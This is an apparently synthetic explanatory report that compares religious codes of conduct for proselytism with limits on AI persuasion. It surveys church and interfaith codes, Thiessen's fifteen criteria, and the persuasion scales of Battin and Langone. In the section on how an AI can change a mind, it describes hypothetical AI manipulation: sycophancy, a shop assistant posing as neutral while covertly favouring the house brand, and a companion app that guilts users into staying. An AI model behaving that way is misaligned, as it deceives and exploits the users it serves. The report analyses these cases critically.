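# What ethical codes for proselytism and evangelism can teach about limits on AI persuasion

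## What is the difference between witness and proselytism, and why compare them with AI persuasion?

Proselytising is the deliberate attempt to bring someone to a new religion or church. Many Christians regard it as a duty, and Muslims have a comparable practice in *da'wa*, the invitation to Islam. People who seek converts and people who resent them have argued for centuries about which methods are fair. The usual answer is to distinguish witness, which means telling others what one believes and why while leaving them free to reject it, from conversion won by pressure, deception, gifts or the exploitation of weakness. Churches have put that distinction into voluntary codes of conduct, philosophers have tried to state it as general criteria, and some governments have written it into law.

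People ask AI chatbots and assistants about politics, medicine, money and faith, and some change their minds as a result. There is no agreement on when it is acceptable for an AI system to change someone's mind. The codes for missionaries may help, because the people who wrote them had to decide how far anyone may go in changing another person's deepest convictions.

### How "proselyte" became an accusation

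The Greek word *prosēlytos* meant a stranger or newcomer. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Proselyte*, it had a local and mainly political sense as early as 300 BC, and the Septuagint, the ancient Greek translation of the Hebrew scriptures, commonly uses it for a foreigner living in Palestine. By the time of the New Testament it had become a religious term for a convert to Judaism. The word was not pejorative, but making proselytes was sometimes condemned, as when Jesus attacks the Pharisees in Matthew 23:15 for crossing sea and land to make a single one.

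Over the following centuries, the word *proselyte* spread beyond Judaism. The Dictionaries of the Scots Language, under *Proselit*, quote a writer of about 1400 who explained a proselyte as a pagan turned Jew. They also quote a 1646 correspondent who doubted that the Independents, a party in the English Civil War, would ever be real proselytes to monarchy. In 1828 the American lexicographer Noah Webster applied the word to converts to any opinion, system or party, and mentioned converts to the theories of the chemist Lavoisier.

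The word "proselytism" was sometimes used critically before the twentieth century, although church historians usually date its bad reputation to then. Lawrence Uzzell, in *Don't Call it Proselytism*, quotes Edmund Burke complaining in 1790 that the French *philosophes* had a spirit of proselytism "in the most fanatical degree", and the Anglican Edward Pusey worrying in 1842 that looking like a proselytising church would unsettle many of its own children. *A Report of the International Consultation*, completed in 2002 by delegates of the Catholic Church and the World Evangelical Alliance, an international body of evangelical Protestants, takes the usual view that mission work and proselytism were largely synonymous and unobjectionable until the twentieth century. In 1961 the World Council of Churches, a fellowship of mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches, gave the offence an official definition,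 calling proselytism "a corruption of Christian witness" that works by cajolery, bribery, undue pressure or intimidation.

Uzzell, an Orthodox Christian who campaigns for religious freedom, once told an adviser to a Siberian governor that he believed in proselytism and practised it. The adviser's surprise convinced Uzzell that the man had only ever heard the word used as a term of abuse. Uzzell also points out that nobody speaks of feminist or environmentalist proselytism, though those movements seek converts too. Webster's readers might have used the word that way. That older, wider usage is more convenient for a comparison with AI, which mostly concerns secular opinions.

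### Two complaints under one name

The modern accusation covers two different complaints, one about whom the missionary approaches and the other about how.

The complaint about who is targeted is often called sheep-stealing, which means winning members from another church. The Pontifical Council for Promoting Christian Unity's *Evangelization, Proselytism and Common Witness*, from Catholic–Pentecostal talks held between 1990 and 1997, starts from a similar definition of proselytism as a "disrespectful, insensitive and uncharitable effort" to move a Christian's allegiance from one church to another. Whether an act fits this definition depends partly on who is already a Christian, and churches disagree about that. According to the Catholic–Evangelical consultation, evangelicals tend to see a baptised person without living faith as a Christian in name only, who needs the Gospel as much as anyone.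 Catholics consider the same person lapsed but still Christian, and take offence when evangelicals treat Catholics in general as unconverted. Some Orthodox leaders go further and claim "canonical territory", regions they say other churches should leave alone because one faith has deep roots there. Uzzell objects that this in effect assigns religion by ethnicity, so that a Pole in Russia ought to be Catholic and an Uzbek ought to be Muslim.

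Objections to how people proselytise concern force, lies, bribes and preying on need, and they apply whoever the hearer is. A doctrinal note on evangelisation (Holy See, 2007) describes proselytism in the negative sense as promoting a religion by means and for motives that "do not safeguard the freedom and dignity of the human person".

Either complaint can apply without the other. Suppose a Baptist explains her faith honestly to a practising Catholic neighbour, who thinks it over and changes church. The Baptist has drawn a member away from another church, but she has done nothing underhand. Uzzell describes some missionaries in Russia who made desperately poor people sit through a Protestant service before giving them a free meal. That would be wrong even if none of those people had ever belonged to a church. The Catholic and Pentecostal delegates did not fully settle the Baptist's case.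 They accepted that a free change of church after a fair hearing is not automatically proselytism, but they also held that legitimate witness never suggests or encourages such a change.

The rules obviously relevant to AI are those against improper means of persuasion, which protect the listener, rather than those against sheep-stealing (recruiting members from other churches), which protect a community's claim on its members.

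### One usage for a disputed word

The Canadian philosopher Elmer Thiessen, in *The Ethics of Evangelism* (2011), treats "evangelism" and "proselytising" as synonyms and as ethically neutral. He fears that having two words for essentially the same activity lets people avoid the issue. Uzzell sees missionaries doing this when they call their own work evangelism and their rivals' proselytism. He finds no rigorous distinction between the terms in canon law or theological dictionaries.

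The delegates in the Pontifical Council for Promoting Christian Unity's dialogue with the Pentecostals drew the opposite lesson. They thought the confusion came from treating "proselytism" and "evangelism" as synonyms, and that it had spread to legislators, some of whom have passed "anti-proselytism" laws that prohibit or greatly restrict any Christian evangelism. Both worries seem justified. Bert Beach, an Adventist scholar whom Uzzell quotes with approval, would drop the word "proselytism" and speak of "improper evangelism" instead.

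This report uses "proselytising" in Thiessen's neutral sense and adds "improper" when the practice is wrong. Improper proselytism means seeking converts by illegitimate means such as force, deception, inducement or the exploitation of weakness. Evangelism is Christian witness that openly hopes for conversion, and conversion is a change of religious belief, usually with a change of behaviour, identity and community. Witness and proselytising can therefore overlap. The honest Baptist is witnessing, evangelising and, if she means to win her neighbour over, proselytising as well. A person who answers a colleague's question about prayer and hopes for nothing in particular is only witnessing. This usage conflicts somewhat with church documents, which often condemn "proselytism" without qualification when they mean the improper kind.

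Some people object to proselytising even when it is done scrupulously. Thiessen lists their arguments that persuasion is wrong in itself, that religious claims are too uncertain to press on anyone, and that proselytising is inherently arrogant, intolerant or coercive. He rejects all of these, though he grants some truth to the charge that evangelism has caused resentment and even war. Mainstream Jewish law, as Uzzell describes it from outside the tradition, imposes a duty to discourage Gentiles who want to convert, even though the word "proselytism" got its religious meaning from converts to Judaism. By contrast, *Christian witness in a multi-religious world*, issued in 2011 by the World Council of Churches, the Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue and the World Evangelical Alliance, calls witness "essential for every Christian", but also requires full respect for all human beings.

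### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and inducement

Persuasion means using communication to try to change what someone believes or does. A woman who shows her husband the family's fuel bills and argues for selling the car is persuading him. Persuasion is neither good nor bad in itself.

Manipulation is influence that works by getting round a person's judgement instead of informing it. A man who makes his sister feel guilty for hesitating to lend him money is manipulating her. Philosophers have had trouble saying what all such cases share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most theories into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each fits some cases poorly. "Hidden influence" describes subliminal advertising well, but not a teenager openly nagging for a new phone, so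 "getting round" a person's judgement has to include wearing them down. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) places manipulation among rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and thinks a broad theory of it is still lacking.

Coercion is pressure that leaves a person no reasonable way to refuse. A manager who tells an employee to sign a petition or lose the job is coercing the employee. *The Belmont Report*, the US government's 1979 statement of ethics for research on human subjects, counts only overt threats of harm as coercion. Thiessen also counts psychological and social pressure. This wider definition suits religion better, since a family or a village can make refusal nearly impossible without threatening anyone.

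An inducement is a benefit offered so that someone will adopt a belief or join a group; Indian statutes call it allurement. Few people object to some inducements, such as a gym's free month for new members. Thiessen classes inducements to convert as coercion, whereas *The Belmont Report* distinguishes offers from threats and calls improper offers "undue influence". The report adds a point that matters for missionaries, which is that an ordinarily acceptable offer can become undue if the person is especially vulnerable. Vulnerability here means any condition or situation, lasting or temporary, that makes someone less able to weigh or refuse an appeal. A free lunch after a talk is a small courtesy to a student, but it could be an undue influence on someone who has not eaten for two days.

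The borders between these terms are not sharp. In a 1986 example reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagine a doctor who makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset him. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course and could still refuse, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden and her colleagues class this as manipulation. A missionary who runs the only clinic in a district could put a patient in the same position without intending to.

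### Three ways an AI system can change a mind

AI persuasion here means any change in a person's beliefs or actions that an AI system's output causes, whether or not anyone intended it. Ordinary persuasion requires someone to be trying to persuade, but this definition is deliberately broader because the cases differ mainly in who, if anyone, is trying.

In the most familiar case, a person or group uses an AI system to spread its own message. A campaign might have a model write ten thousand letters, each personalised using what the campaign knows about the recipient. A mission society could likewise use a chatbot to answer enquirers. The persuader is still human and the system is a tool, though unlike a printing press it can write and reply.

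An assistant can also shift views as a by-product of helping. When a student asks for a summary of the arguments over rent control, the order of the points and the choice of facts can leave the student leaning one way, even though nobody chose that direction. Sycophancy, a system's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, can have a similar effect by hardening an opinion the user already held. Some tilt is unavoidable, since every summary has to begin somewhere. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in presentation meant to improve people's choices, make much the same point about doctors, who must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford entry counters that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not entitle a man to shove a rival for the same job out of the door. Similarly, an accidental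 tilt in an assistant becomes at least partly deliberate if the company notices it and keeps it because it likes the result.

The remaining case is a system that steers people towards an end its user did not choose. That end may come from the developer, who trains the model, or from the operator, who builds a product on it and sets its instructions. A shop's AI assistant might present itself as neutral while following the operator's instruction to favour the house brand. The end may also arise without anyone intending it. A companion app whose training rewarded long conversations could learn to make users feel guilty about leaving. A user who thinks an assistant works for them has little reason to be on guard, like someone who signs up for free language lessons and discovers weeks later that they are recruiting meetings.

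### Why missionaries make a useful comparison

Rules about persuasion are often written to stop swindlers. Missionaries are a harder case because many of them believe what they say. The Catholic and Pentecostal delegates said they were motivated by love for Christ, obedience to his command to make disciples, and the desire for unbelievers to receive eternal life. A rule against greed does not restrain people with these motives, and a rule against lying restrains them only a little. AI developers can be sincere in the same way. A company that believes its system gives sound advice about vaccines may well be right, and it has a strong motive to let the system push people to accept that advice.

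Many Pentecostals expect Christ to return soon, which makes evangelism urgent, and someone who believes eternity is at stake may see tactful silence as negligence. Even so, the delegates condemned manipulation, including the exaggeration of biblical promises. They did not accept the good they hoped to do as an excuse for manipulating people.

Religion also lacks a judge whom all sides accept. Uzzell calls modern governments "ludicrously ill-equipped" to rule on such matters. The United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert, argued in 2012 that this freedom covers non-coercive attempts to convert others, and that anyone who wants to restrict them bears the burden of proof. Rules that people of different faiths could share had to deal with conduct, because those people could not agree on whether the missionary was right. Much the same holds when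 people ask an AI system about abortion or immigration, but not when they ask about the dose of a drug, which somebody can check.

Finally, the two parties are often unequal. The Second Vatican Council, in a passage that The Holy See repeats, warned against dishonest or improper persuasion "especially when dealing with poor or uneducated people". The Special Rapporteur had similar worries about schools, prisons, the police and the army, and about disaster relief that comes with an expectation of conversion, though he wanted the facts of each case examined before anyone called it coercion. Missionaries do not always have the advantage. Pentecostals have usually been the minority where they clashed with Catholics, and have suffered for it. An AI system has different advantages, because it does not tire and may hold a long record of what its user has said, but the user can end the conversation.

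Missionaries and their critics have worked out rules on vulnerable audiences, inducements, disclosure and persistence. These rules might also apply to AI systems that try to change a person's mind, unless the rules depend on something that a human witness has and an AI system may lack, such as a personal belief to testify to.

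## What do religious codes of conduct allow and forbid?

Here, a code of conduct is a set of rules that a religious body adopts for itself, without the force of law. Churches began writing such codes for missionaries in the mid-twentieth century, usually after a quarrel over converts. The first codes deal mainly with churches that take one another's members. Some later codes are more useful for a comparison with AI, because Muslims and secular humanists helped with them and the rules had to make sense to listeners who shared none of the missionary's beliefs.

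### From protecting churches to protecting listeners

From its foundation in 1948, the World Council of Churches wanted its members to cooperate, but some of them were recruiting from others. *Religious freedom* (1966) recounts that the Oxford Conference, an earlier ecumenical gathering, had already objected to churches that attract another church's members by "non-spiritual means". In 1956, five years before it officially defined the offence, the Council issued a report that distinguished "Christian witness" from "improper proselytism". *Codes of conduct for religious persuasion* (Richards, Svendsen and Bless, 2010), in which three lawyers compare nineteen codes, notes that the European Court of Human Rights later cited the report.

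The Catholic bishops took up the subject in a different debate, over whether states should grant freedom to every religion, which Catholic doctrine had long been reluctant to support. In section 4 of the Second Vatican Council's *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965), they claimed a right for all religious communities to teach and witness in public, but said that anyone who spreads a faith should avoid whatever "might seem to carry a hint of coercion" and any persuasion that is dishonourable or unworthy. They did not explain what makes persuasion unworthy. "Might seem" is a demanding standard, because a missionary who pressed nobody could still break the rule by appearing to.

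The bishops gave two reasons for the rule. The first is that people have a duty to seek the truth about God and cannot do so without both psychological freedom and freedom from external coercion. The second is that faith is by nature a free act, so a missionary who forces a conversion does not get the faith he wanted. A political campaign has no comparable reason for restraint, because a vote won by pressure counts as much as any other.

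Mayer's *The Joint Working Group* lists a joint 1970 study of proselytism by Catholics and the World Council of Churches. The Council's *Authentic Christian Witness* (1977), a paper on relations with Jews, repeats the study's definition of proselytism. The definition covers any violation of a person's right to be free from external coercion in religion, whether that person is "Christian or non-Christian", so the injured party could now be a Jew or a Hindu as well as a rival church.

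### Eight examples from Catholics and Pentecostals

The delegates to the Pontifical Council for Promoting Christian Unity's talks with Pentecostals had plenty of recent insults to discuss. Catholics resented Pentecostals who assumed that Catholics were not Christians at all and led them into newly founded fellowships. Pentecostals resented Catholics who called them sects, "rapacious wolves" or, in Spanish, tambourines. In their 1997 report the delegates called proselytism unethical and gave eight examples, without claiming that the list was complete:

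- promoting one's own community dishonestly, for instance by comparing its ideals with another church's failings;
- remaining ignorant of another tradition when the facts are easy to find;
- wilfully misrepresenting what other Christians believe and do;
- force, coercion, mockery or intimidation, including social and economic pressure;
- cajolery and manipulation, including the exaggeration of biblical promises;
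- abusing mass media in a way that disrespects another faith and manipulates the audience;
- casting unwarranted doubt on other people's sincerity;
- competitive evangelism directed against other Christian bodies.

Most of this list protects rival churches, but the items on coercion, manipulation and mass media also protect the listener. The mass media item is the closest the older texts come to a rule about technology, and it covers only uses that are both disrespectful and manipulative. A television preacher who frightened lonely viewers into joining his church without insulting anyone would not break that rule, but he would break the general one on manipulation. Oddly, the list has no item on gifts.

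A preacher who repeats a falsehood about Catholic doctrine in good faith still breaks the rule about ignorance if he could easily have checked it. Applied to AI, the rule would make a developer responsible for its system's errors about other people's views if a little testing would have found them.

The delegates had no authority to bind their churches to the report. They offered the American evangelist Billy Graham as a model. He sought the agreement of local churches, including Catholic ones, before a campaign. When a churchgoer responded to his preaching, that person's own church took over the pastoral care.

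In the same year, the World Council took a harder line in *Towards Common Witness*, calling on churches to renounce proselytism and avoid every form of competition in mission. According to Richards and colleagues, Orthodox clerics helped to draft it. Western missionaries had arrived in large numbers in Eastern Europe after the Soviet Union fell, and in 1992 and 1996 Armenian patriarchs had protested that Armenia was not a mission field and that their church needed time to recover from seventy years of Soviet rule.

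### Codes that cross religious lines

Two codes from 2009 have a different character, because people of several convictions worked on them.

The Oslo Coalition's *Missionary activities and human rights* (2009) came out of four years of consultation, including a conference on Christian and Muslim mission that ended in calls for a code. The Coalition is a network of religious and secular groups, and its advisers on this project included the Islamic Council of Norway and the Norwegian Humanist Association. The Coalition based the rules on human rights treaties instead of scripture. Missionaries may claim that their religion is true and criticise other religions, if the criticism is well reasoned and free of hostility and ridicule. They may go from door to door if they respect privacy and local custom. Religious schools and charities should be open about who runs them.

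The Coalition also wrote rules for the people missionaries approach. They should recognise that missionaries have a right to speak, and that a woman may change her religion whatever her husband or family decides. If they think a missionary's methods are unethical, they should talk first to those involved and then to the organisation's leaders. Next they should try mediation, ideally through an interreligious council, and turn to the law only as a last resort.

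The Christian Muslim Forum's *Ethical Guidelines for Christian and Muslim Witness in Britain* (2009) are much shorter, with ten points on a single page. The Forum grew out of the Archbishop of Canterbury's call in 1997 for more regular dialogue between the two religions. Musharraf Hussain, who has chaired it, recalled that the drafting began in scepticism and mistrust and ended in cooperation. Both sides agreed not to manipulate people in need or in a personal crisis, not to attach any inducement to an invitation to convert, and to tell people beforehand when an event will include the sharing of faith. They also agreed to respect a member's decision to leave, and not to force that person to stay or harass them afterwards. Most Christian codes hardly cover how a community should treat members who leave.

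Ibrahim Mogra of the Muslim Council of Britain made the Muslim case for the guidelines at their launch. In Christian Today's *New guidelines to help Christians and Muslims share faith*, he described Christianity and Islam as missionary religions that are always "vying with each other for converts", and said they should be able to speak with conviction without ridiculing anyone. Some critics thought the guidelines too restrictive. WholeReason's *10 Commandments of Ethical Witness* (2009), a Christian blog post, reports that some conservative Christians feared others would use them to stifle criticism, even moral condemnation. Michael Nazir-Ali, then Bishop of Rochester and the son of a convert from Islam, complained instead that many British Muslim leaders had kept silent about apostasy. The Christian Muslim Forum pointed to its rule on converts and argued that a saying attributed to Muhammad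 about apostates belonged to a time when leaving Islam amounted to treason, and that the Qur'an does not prescribe execution.

Few codes come from outside Christianity. Richards and colleagues found twelve codes written by a single faith or a group of churches, and all twelve are Christian. The International Center for Law and Religion Studies' *Missionary Codes of Conduct*, a longer list, has no Hindu or Buddhist code either. Non-Christians mostly appear as partners of Christian groups. The Islamic Council of Norway joined the Church of Norway in a 2007 declaration on the right to convert, and the UK's Hindu Christian Forum adopted a code of good practice in 2005. The shortage of non-Christian codes may reflect which religions run large missionary organisations, or just who compiled the lists. Missionaries often approach Hindus and Buddhists, who have had little say in the codes' wording.

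### The 2011 text and the 2025 revision

*Christian witness in a multi-religious world* has by far the widest backing. At its launch in 2011, the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) reported that its sponsors represented nearly 90 percent of the world's Christians. The work began at Lariano, Italy, in May 2006, where members of different religions helped describe the problem by discussing their experience of conversion. They agreed that everyone may invite others to understand their faith, but not by violating other people's rights and religious sensibilities. Christians then wrote the code without them, discussing matters such as family, marketing and violence at Toulouse in August 2007 and finishing the text at Bangkok in January 2011.

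The World Council of Churches, Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue and World Evangelical Alliance set out twelve principles. Several are pious generalities, but others are fairly definite. Under principle 4, Christians should not exploit poverty or offer "allurements", including financial rewards, in their charitable work. Principle 5 applies the same idea to ministries of healing, where sick people may be easy to persuade. Principle 6 rejects violence, "even psychological or social", and the abuse of power. Principle 10 allows Christians to criticize another religion if they do so respectfully and do not bear false witness.

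Principle 11 requires that converts have enough time to reflect and prepare, because changing religion is a decisive step. The rule is unusual because it applies after the missionary has succeeded, while most rules restrain persuaders who are still trying to win someone over. The missionary must slow down at the point where salespeople generally hurry to close the sale.

The newest revision is the Conference of European Churches' *Charta Oecumenica* (2025), which appeared on 5 November 2025. The Conference and the Catholic bishops' councils of Europe first signed the charter in 2001. CTC Infohub's *An updated Charta Oecumenica* reports that more than 70 churches and church bodies sent in over 450 pages of comments on the draft. Pope Leo XIV received the signatories and, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Address of the Holy Father* (2025), said the charter was revised because the challenges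 Christians face are changing.

The signatories of the Charta promise not to coerce anyone to convert through "moral pressure or material incentive", and not to hinder anyone who wants to enter a faith freely. They also renounce institutional missions to Jews but keep the right to give personal testimony. In a new chapter, they name artificial intelligence among the technologies reshaping social life and call for digital literacy and ethical guidelines. Elsewhere they list "digital spaces" among the places where Christians should proclaim the Gospel. They do not connect the two passages, so the Charta has no rule on whether an AI system may proclaim the Gospel.

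The two 2009 codes have not changed. The Christian Muslim Forum's *Resources on Christian Muslim relations* still lists the original guidelines. The Oslo Coalition had its rules translated into Arabic, Bahasa, German and Russian, and later considered what states may restrict.

### Five common rules

Five rules recur, though few of the texts contain all of them.

| Text | No force | No inducement | No exploitation of need | No misrepresentation | Time to reflect |
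|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Vatican Council, 1965 | Not even a hint of coercion | No specific rule | Special care with poor or uneducated people | Only implied, in the ban on dishonourable persuasion | No specific rule |
| Pontifical Council for Promoting Christian Unity, 1997 (the eight examples) | Includes mockery and economic pressure | No specific rule | No specific rule | Covers unfair comparison and avoidable ignorance | No specific rule |
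| Oslo Coalition, 2009 | No coercion or manipulation | Care in promising worldly benefits; no religious conditions on charity | Detailed rules for several groups | No misrepresentation of other faiths; openness about affiliation | For people in vulnerable situations |
| Christian Muslim Forum, 2009 | No coercion, above all of children and vulnerable adults | No inducement of any kind | No manipulation of need or crisis | Honesty about one's faith and motives | No specific rule |
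| World Council of Churches, Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue and World Evangelical Alliance, 2011 | Includes psychological and social violence | No allurements in acts of service | Covers poverty and the need for healing | No false witness about other religions | For every convert |
| Conference of European Churches, 2025 | No moral pressure to convert | No material incentive to convert | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

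Only the rule against force appears in all six codes. Two codes ask for time to reflect, and one of them, the Oslo Coalition's, does so only when a religious organisation is helping someone in a vulnerable situation. The column on misrepresentation combines two duties. The churches were mostly concerned with lies about other religions, while the Christian Muslim Forum and the Oslo Coalition also wanted missionaries to be honest about themselves. A missionary who advertises an English class and then uses it to talk about Islam has misled people about his purpose, even if he describes Islam accurately.

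### Where the codes disagree

Some texts forbid what others allow. Two ecumenical codes call it a scandal to present one's own church as "the true church", but the Oslo Coalition accepts that missionaries make claims to truth. The World Council treated some house calls and media campaigns as coercive in *Towards Common Witness*, while the Coalition accepts house calls with conditions.

Criticism is also contentious. CrossGlobal Link, a network of mission agencies, published a text that treats evangelism as a sin when it is insensitive to people's feelings. The Oslo rule seems to me better on logic than on tact, because a ban on ridicule changes only how a missionary speaks, while a ban on criticism also withholds reasons the listener might want.

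Even the requirement to be honest has an exception. The Oslo Coalition does not recommend undercover missions, but would consider them where a government seriously violates the religious freedom of the people concerned. Such an exception is easy to abuse, since the missionary usually decides whether it applies.

The European Court has protected door-to-door preaching and harsh criticism of other faiths, but Richards and colleagues are too quick to conclude that the stricter codes therefore conflict with international law. Human rights treaties mainly limit governments, and a church that tells its own missionaries not to knock on doors doesn't take away anyone else's right to do so. Richards and colleagues accept this about a church's internal rules. Their stronger objection is to churches that hold up such rules as a standard for everybody, including rivals who never agreed to them.

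### Voluntary rules against regulation

None of these texts provides for inspections or fines. Their sponsors expected them to spread by imitation. The Oslo Coalition wrote that its rules were not meant for everyone to follow as written, and hoped that organisations would use them to write their own. Olav Fykse Tveit, then general secretary of the World Council, expressed the same hope for the 2011 text.

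Religious belief is part of the motive for restraint. The Christian Muslim Forum's second guideline is that only God can convert people, and the 2011 text likewise calls conversion the work of the Holy Spirit. A missionary who believes this can accept a refusal without seeing it as a failure, whereas a company that measures its chatbot by how many users it wins over has to count each refusal against it.

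Richards and colleagues argue that voluntary codes can do more than regulation to prevent conflict. Like Uzzell, they doubt that officials are competent to judge religious matters, and they add that regulation usually comes after the damage is done. People who preach because conscience compels them are also unlikely to stop because of a rule they consider illegitimate. Regulation is nonetheless common. Richards and colleagues cite a Pew Forum count in which 75 of 198 countries had laws that directly or indirectly prohibit religious persuasion, and argue that such laws burden minorities most and can make violence worse.

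In their view, a code has the advantage that the people who must follow it helped write it. It can also set higher standards than a state could fairly impose, and it can change faster when methods change. The penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. Religious charities depend on donations and care about their reputation, and critics can easily accuse a group of hypocrisy if it signs a code and ignores it.

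The lawyers concede that there is no other enforcement, and they warn that a code can work like a cartel. Established churches can use it, as a trade association might, to keep newcomers out while appearing to protect the public. The lawyers see *Towards Common Witness* this way, and conclude that the best codes have drafters from several worldviews, a general audience and a basis in human rights. The same suspicion is reasonable when AI companies write rules for their own models, and users and smaller competitors may want to know who helped draft them.

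The argument is plausible but rests on analogy. The lawyers take their evidence for self-regulation from finance, medicine and corporate codes, and they infer a code's effectiveness largely from who wrote it and for whom. They offer no figures on whether missionaries comply. They also had a stake in the question. One sat on the board of the Oslo Coalition, whose code they present as a model. The other two were fellows of a centre at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Mormon church, and Mormons were among the groups the Armenian patriarchs had complained about.

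### Do missionaries obey them?

The available evidence is indirect and not very encouraging. More than forty years after the first report, the moderator of the World Council of Churches (1998) told its assembly in Harare that aggressive evangelism had increased in recent years, with churches competing "in an almost free-market spirit". A speaker for the World Evangelical Alliance apologised at Toulouse in 2007 for any case in which evangelicals had unduly pressured people to convert. The sponsors of the Conference of European Churches' Charta admit that churches in some regions have made little use of it, though elsewhere it has led to partnerships and mutual recognition of baptism.

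Churches copy the codes. About a year after the Bangkok meeting, a consultation in India proposed the rule on time to reflect as a guiding principle for mission there, according to the World Council of Churches' *Christians in India call for a respectful approach to mission* (2012). But a church can adopt a rule without its missionaries changing what they do, and nobody seems to have counted how many change.

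The Harare complaint does not quite prove that the codes failed, since many of the missionaries in Eastern Europe belonged to groups that had never accepted them. Pentecostal denominations have found it easier to regulate their own ministers. Their bylaws cover how close together two congregations may be and whose permission a new one needs. The delegates to the talks of the Pontifical Council for Promoting Christian Unity reported that these bylaws work because the ministers subject to them recognise one another.

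## Can ethical persuasion be told apart from manipulation by general criteria?

Code drafters could simply list the practices their members resented, but a general test should also cover methods that no drafter had thought of. Thiessen made an unusually detailed attempt at such a test. He writes openly as a committed evangelical in the Mennonite tradition. Dowhower (2012), in *Book Review*, quotes him calling his book "an exercise of advocacy, not of disinterested neutrality".

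Thiessen wanted sceptics as well as evangelists to accept his criteria, so he began with the dignity of persons. Immanuel Kant gave that idea its secular form, and Christians can derive it from the belief that God made human beings in his image. Thiessen added care for persons because he agreed with some feminist writers that an ethics of rights alone is incomplete.

### Fifteen criteria

Thiessen derives fifteen criteria from that starting point. They fall into five groups.

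| Group | Criterion | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | Dignity | Treating someone as an object or a pawn in a religious body's programme |
| | Care | Seeking a convert without love and concern for the person |
| Coercion | Physical | Force or the threat of it |
| | Psychological | Excessive psychological manipulation |
| | Social | Exploiting an imbalance of power |
| | Inducement | Enticing people with money, gifts or privileges |
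| Truth | Rationality | Trying to sidestep human reason entirely |
| | Truthfulness | Saying what is false |
| | Humility | Presenting one's claims arrogantly |
| Motive | Motivation | Acting mainly from something other than love for humanity |
| | Results | Preoccupation with success and church growth |
| Pluralism | Tolerance | Hostility, insults and abuse towards other beliefs, though not criticism of them |
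| | Identity | Disregard for people's ties to their community |
| | Culture | Disregard for cultural differences |
| | Golden Rule | Claiming a right to seek converts while denying it to others |

An onlooker can check whether a preacher threatened or paid somebody. Nobody can see humility or love directly, and a missionary may be mistaken about his own. (It is harder still to say what would count as a motive in an AI system.)

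Two of the criteria each depend heavily on one qualifier. Thiessen forbids "excessive" psychological manipulation, which suggests that a moderate amount is acceptable. He also forbids appeals that sidestep reason "entirely", which would not rule out an evangelist playing frightening music for an hour and then arguing for five minutes.

In Thiessen's 2011 book, the Golden Rule was about rights. In a 2018 book for Christian readers, he made it a test of method: "Evangelize others as you yourself would like to be evangelized". Chan, in *The Scandal of Evangelism*, considers this his most useful guideline. The newer version is easy to remember, but people who enjoy theological arguments will judge their own methods too leniently by it.

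In *Doing Evangelism Ethically*, an Anglican booklet that draws on Thiessen, Wakefield describes an evening that failed the older version. When he was a young man in Sheffield, two members of the Unification Church, a new religion founded by the Korean Sun Myung Moon, stopped him in public and invited him to their house. He went with his wife and a Christian friend, and the hosts gave them a meal. When the friend began to explain what Jesus meant to her, the hosts quickly made them leave so that she would not confuse the other guests. Wakefield also wonders whether it was fair of his own party to evangelise in someone else's house.

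### Ranking methods by degree

Other writers have ranked methods instead of listing conditions. In 1990 the philosopher Margaret Battin arranged ways of seeking converts on a scale of aggressiveness. At the mild end, missionaries do good works, make no overt attempt to convert anyone and hope that their example will spread the faith. Uninvited and confrontational approaches come in the middle, along with inducements. Deception and exploitation are at the far end. Battin also meant the scale to rank practices by how wrong they are.

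One of her examples is "flirty fishing". From about 1973 David Berg, the leader of the Children of God, sent women to recruit men by starting sexual relationships with them. His newsletter for 1979 claimed that the women had witnessed to over 250,000 people, "loved" more than 25,000 of them and won nearly 19,000 converts.

Michael Langone, a psychologist who studies cults, published a broader scale in 1985. It has four methods of influence:

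- educative, such as giving information or helping someone clarify a thought;
- advisory, such as recommending a solution;
- persuasive, which includes emotional appeals and the tactics salespeople use to get agreement;
- coercive, which includes severe threats, enforced dependency and physical restraint.

Langone called education and advice "choice-respecting" because the speaker concentrates on getting a message across, and persuasion and coercion "compliance-gaining" because the speaker concentrates on getting the desired response. His chart lists rational argument under both advice and persuasion, depending on the speaker's aim, so a transcript of the argument might look the same in both cases.

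Langone also considered who benefits. Someone who presses people for their own good has what he called a caretaker attitude, which is acceptable towards a young child but not towards a reasonably capable adult. An AI company that pushed its users towards vaccination would have that attitude.

His most practical suggestion was to judge a whole setting instead of a single remark. Observers could attend a three-day workshop, count the techniques they saw and profile its "climate of influence". One emotional appeal in an afternoon of open discussion matters less than a steady run of them. An AI developer with records of thousands of conversations could make such a count more easily than a workshop observer.

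Thiessen objects that Battin's scale makes every attempt to win a convert at least slightly wrong by definition, because it runs from mildly to very aggressive and she measures wrongness by aggressiveness. Battin says at one point that the mildest approach can be wholly non-aggressive, but Thiessen replies that her example excludes any aim of converting people, which makes it church-run social work. He criticises Langone on similar grounds, since teachers and advisers persuade people too. Langone had already moved partway towards this view in 1989 by adding an acceptable kind of persuasion to the choice-respecting side.

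Thiessen is right that nobody can use such a scale to prove that all proselytising is wrong, because the scale is built on that assumption. But a person can hold that view for moral reasons. Christina Reimer came close to it in a 2012 review of Thiessen's book. Reimer, a Christian, finds his criteria commendable but sees narcissism in any effort to convert. Following the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, she thinks an ethical relationship protects the other person's freedom to be different, and that wanting to change someone's faith means wanting to remove that difference.

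That argument may apply too broadly, since a woman who talks her brother out of believing that the earth is flat also removes a difference between them. Thiessen's general defence of persuasion responds to objections of this sort. Reimer's other criticism is harder to answer. She says that he does not clearly separate persuasion in general, which can be as trivial as getting a child to try a new food, from proselytising, which concerns a person's salvation. Nagging a child about food can be acceptable, but nagging in the same way about God would be intolerable, so any scale of pressure probably needs to account for what is at stake.

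### How much pressure is too much?

Chan calls coercion the crux of the debate, and Thiessen's criteria are least precise about it. Some people have refused to convert even under threat of death, so coercion cannot mean pressure that nobody could resist. Thiessen instead uses what ordinary people can resist as the standard, which is sensible but requires an estimate.

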